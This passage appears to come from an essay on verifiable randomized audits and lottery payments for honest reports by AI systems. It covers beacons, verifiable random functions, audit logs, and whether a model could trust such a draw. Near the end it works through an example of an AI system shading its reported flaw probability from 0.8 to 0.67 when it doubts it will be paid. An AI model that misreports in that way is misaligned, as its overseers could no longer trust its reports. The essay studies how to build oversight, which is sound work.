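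The two sides can discourage refusals to reveal by each posting a bond that they lose if they refuse. They can also encrypt their numbers with a time lock, which anyone can open after, say, an hour of computation. If both have to reveal within five minutes, neither can learn the result before deciding whether to cooperate, and refusing only delays the result. *RANDGENER* (2023) points out that in schemes that use delays, a participant who withholds a number after seeing all the others can still learn the result before everyone else does. The overseer should therefore collect the reports before anyone reveals a number.

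### Public beacons and draws that come with a proof

An overseer that can wait until the reports are in can make the draw without keeping a secret. It can publish fingerprints of the reports, name a future time, and make the selection using the number that a public randomness beacon releases then. Anyone can repeat the selection with the same number. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) credits the idea of a beacon to Michael Rabin and says that nobody can predict or manipulate the output of an ideal one. In practice, users may have to trust the beacon's operator. The paper proposes that several parties jointly certify the randomness instead, but leaves a rigorous analysis of such a beacon to future work.

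*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) derives the random number from market data. It runs a fingerprint of the data through a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes many steps in sequence but whose result is quick to check. The delay makes it hard for a trader to work out in time which trades would produce a favorable number.

In Felten's method, revealing the key reveals every draw made with it. An overseer that wants to reveal one draw and keep the others secret can instead use Silvio Micali, Rabin and Salil Vadhan's verifiable random functions. The overseer uses a secret key to compute a random-looking number for each report, along with a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. Each report has only one valid number, so the overseer can't draw again. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) cites Micali, Rabin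 and Vadhan's paper alongside later versions for blockchains. The overseer still chooses the key, so it should publish the public key before a beacon releases a number that also goes into the calculation.

Complicated odds can be made visible too. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) study citizens' assemblies that must meet demographic quotas. In their approach, organizers choose the final assembly by a uniform lottery, which is easy to hold in public. An overseer could similarly publish 1,000 possible audit plans after the reports are in, then draw one three-digit number to choose among them. If a report appears in 210 of the plans, anyone can see that it has a 21% chance of being audited.

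### What a fair draw leaves unproved

Reconstructing the draw shows which reports the overseer had to audit, but not whether it audited them carefully. An auditor could skim a file and record that everything was in order. Planted errors and repeat audits by someone else provide some evidence of care. Reconstructing the draw also can't reveal reports that the overseer left off the list.

Anyone who knows the report and the outcome can recompute the chance of winning a lottery payment and check the draw against it. This check doesn't show whether the winner received the prize. A bank record can show that a person was paid, but if the prize is computing time for an AI system, the developer may hold the only records.

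### Checking an AI developer's log

An AI developer could log a fingerprint of each report as it arrives, give an outside evaluator a copy of the log every day, and use the next beacon number to select 10% of the reports for audits. The evaluator would repeat the selection and ask for the audit records. This check provides much stronger evidence than an audit rate, because a single missing record proves a breach. If the developer had skipped half of the required audits, checking ten of them at random would reveal a missing record 99.9% of the time.

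The evaluator also needs an independent count of reports, perhaps from customers, to find any that the developer never logged. If reports are confidential, zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk listed by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a protocol that combines these proofs with sealed values to produce publicly verifiable logs. The logs can show that a system made all its decisions under the same policy.

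Forethought's draft honesty policy proposes a simpler kind of record for promises to AI systems. The company would mark its most trustworthy statements with special tags and log every authorized use of them. A designated officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter, and the company would promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers. It would also try to include internal records about the policy, including records of violations, in later models' training data. The record would be useful, but outsiders would still depend on the officer's account unless they could inspect the log themselves.

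### Why would a model believe the draw?

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) treats credibility as one of the two main problems in making deals with AI systems, along with whether credible promises would motivate them. A model can't watch officials roll dice, and it gets most of its information through its developer. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could verify in its own forward pass, the run of the network that produces each piece of text. The model would have to use outside tools, and a developer willing to fake a draw could also fake a tool's reply. Even if the model wrote out the whole calculation, it would still depend on being given the real beacon number.

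*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that a model could instead consider how hard the evidence would be to fake. A model that does AI research for its developer needs mostly accurate knowledge of the field, including how to deceive models, so it might recognize evidence that would cost more to fake than the promised payment. This argument is speculative. The post concedes that the developer could sabotage the model's experiments. It also concedes that training on invented documents already makes models believe plausible falsehoods reasonably well, and that larger models show no sign of resisting it better.

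A history of kept promises may help. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But the money changed its behavior no more than a chance to take its objections to Fish, Anthropic's model welfare lead, did. Routine deception in safety tests also weakens such a history. For lotteries, the history has to be longer, because a few wins or losses reveal little about the odds.

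Redwood Research notes that an AI system that doubts a promise will need a more generous offer. With a lottery payment, the effect of doubt also depends on when the system expects the developer to withhold the prize. If it expects the developer to withhold half of all prizes at random, honesty is still its best policy, but its incentive is half as strong. Suppose instead that the system believes its program has a 0.8 chance of containing a flaw, and expects the developer to withhold half of the prizes only if a flaw turns up. This is equivalent to halving the prize's value when there is a flaw, so the system will report 0.67 instead of 0.8. An outside party could hold the prize and promise to pay whether or not a flaw turns up, but the system would have to believe that this party existed and was independent.

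### The cost compared with a fixed rule

In the earlier inspection game, checking every report costs 1 per report, while checking a random 21% costs an average of 0.21. The random rule is therefore cheaper only if running and proving the draw costs less than 0.79 per report. Most of that expense comes from keeping a complete log and paying someone to examine it, since the computing is cheap. A developer can spread the expense over millions of reports, but an overseer with a single question has to bear all of it for one report.

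If the payment is fixed, the reporter can calculate it without a beacon or a log. Using fixed checks saves less work, because someone still has to find out whether the overseer carried them out carefully. Randomizing the checks adds only the work of proving which ones the overseer had to make.
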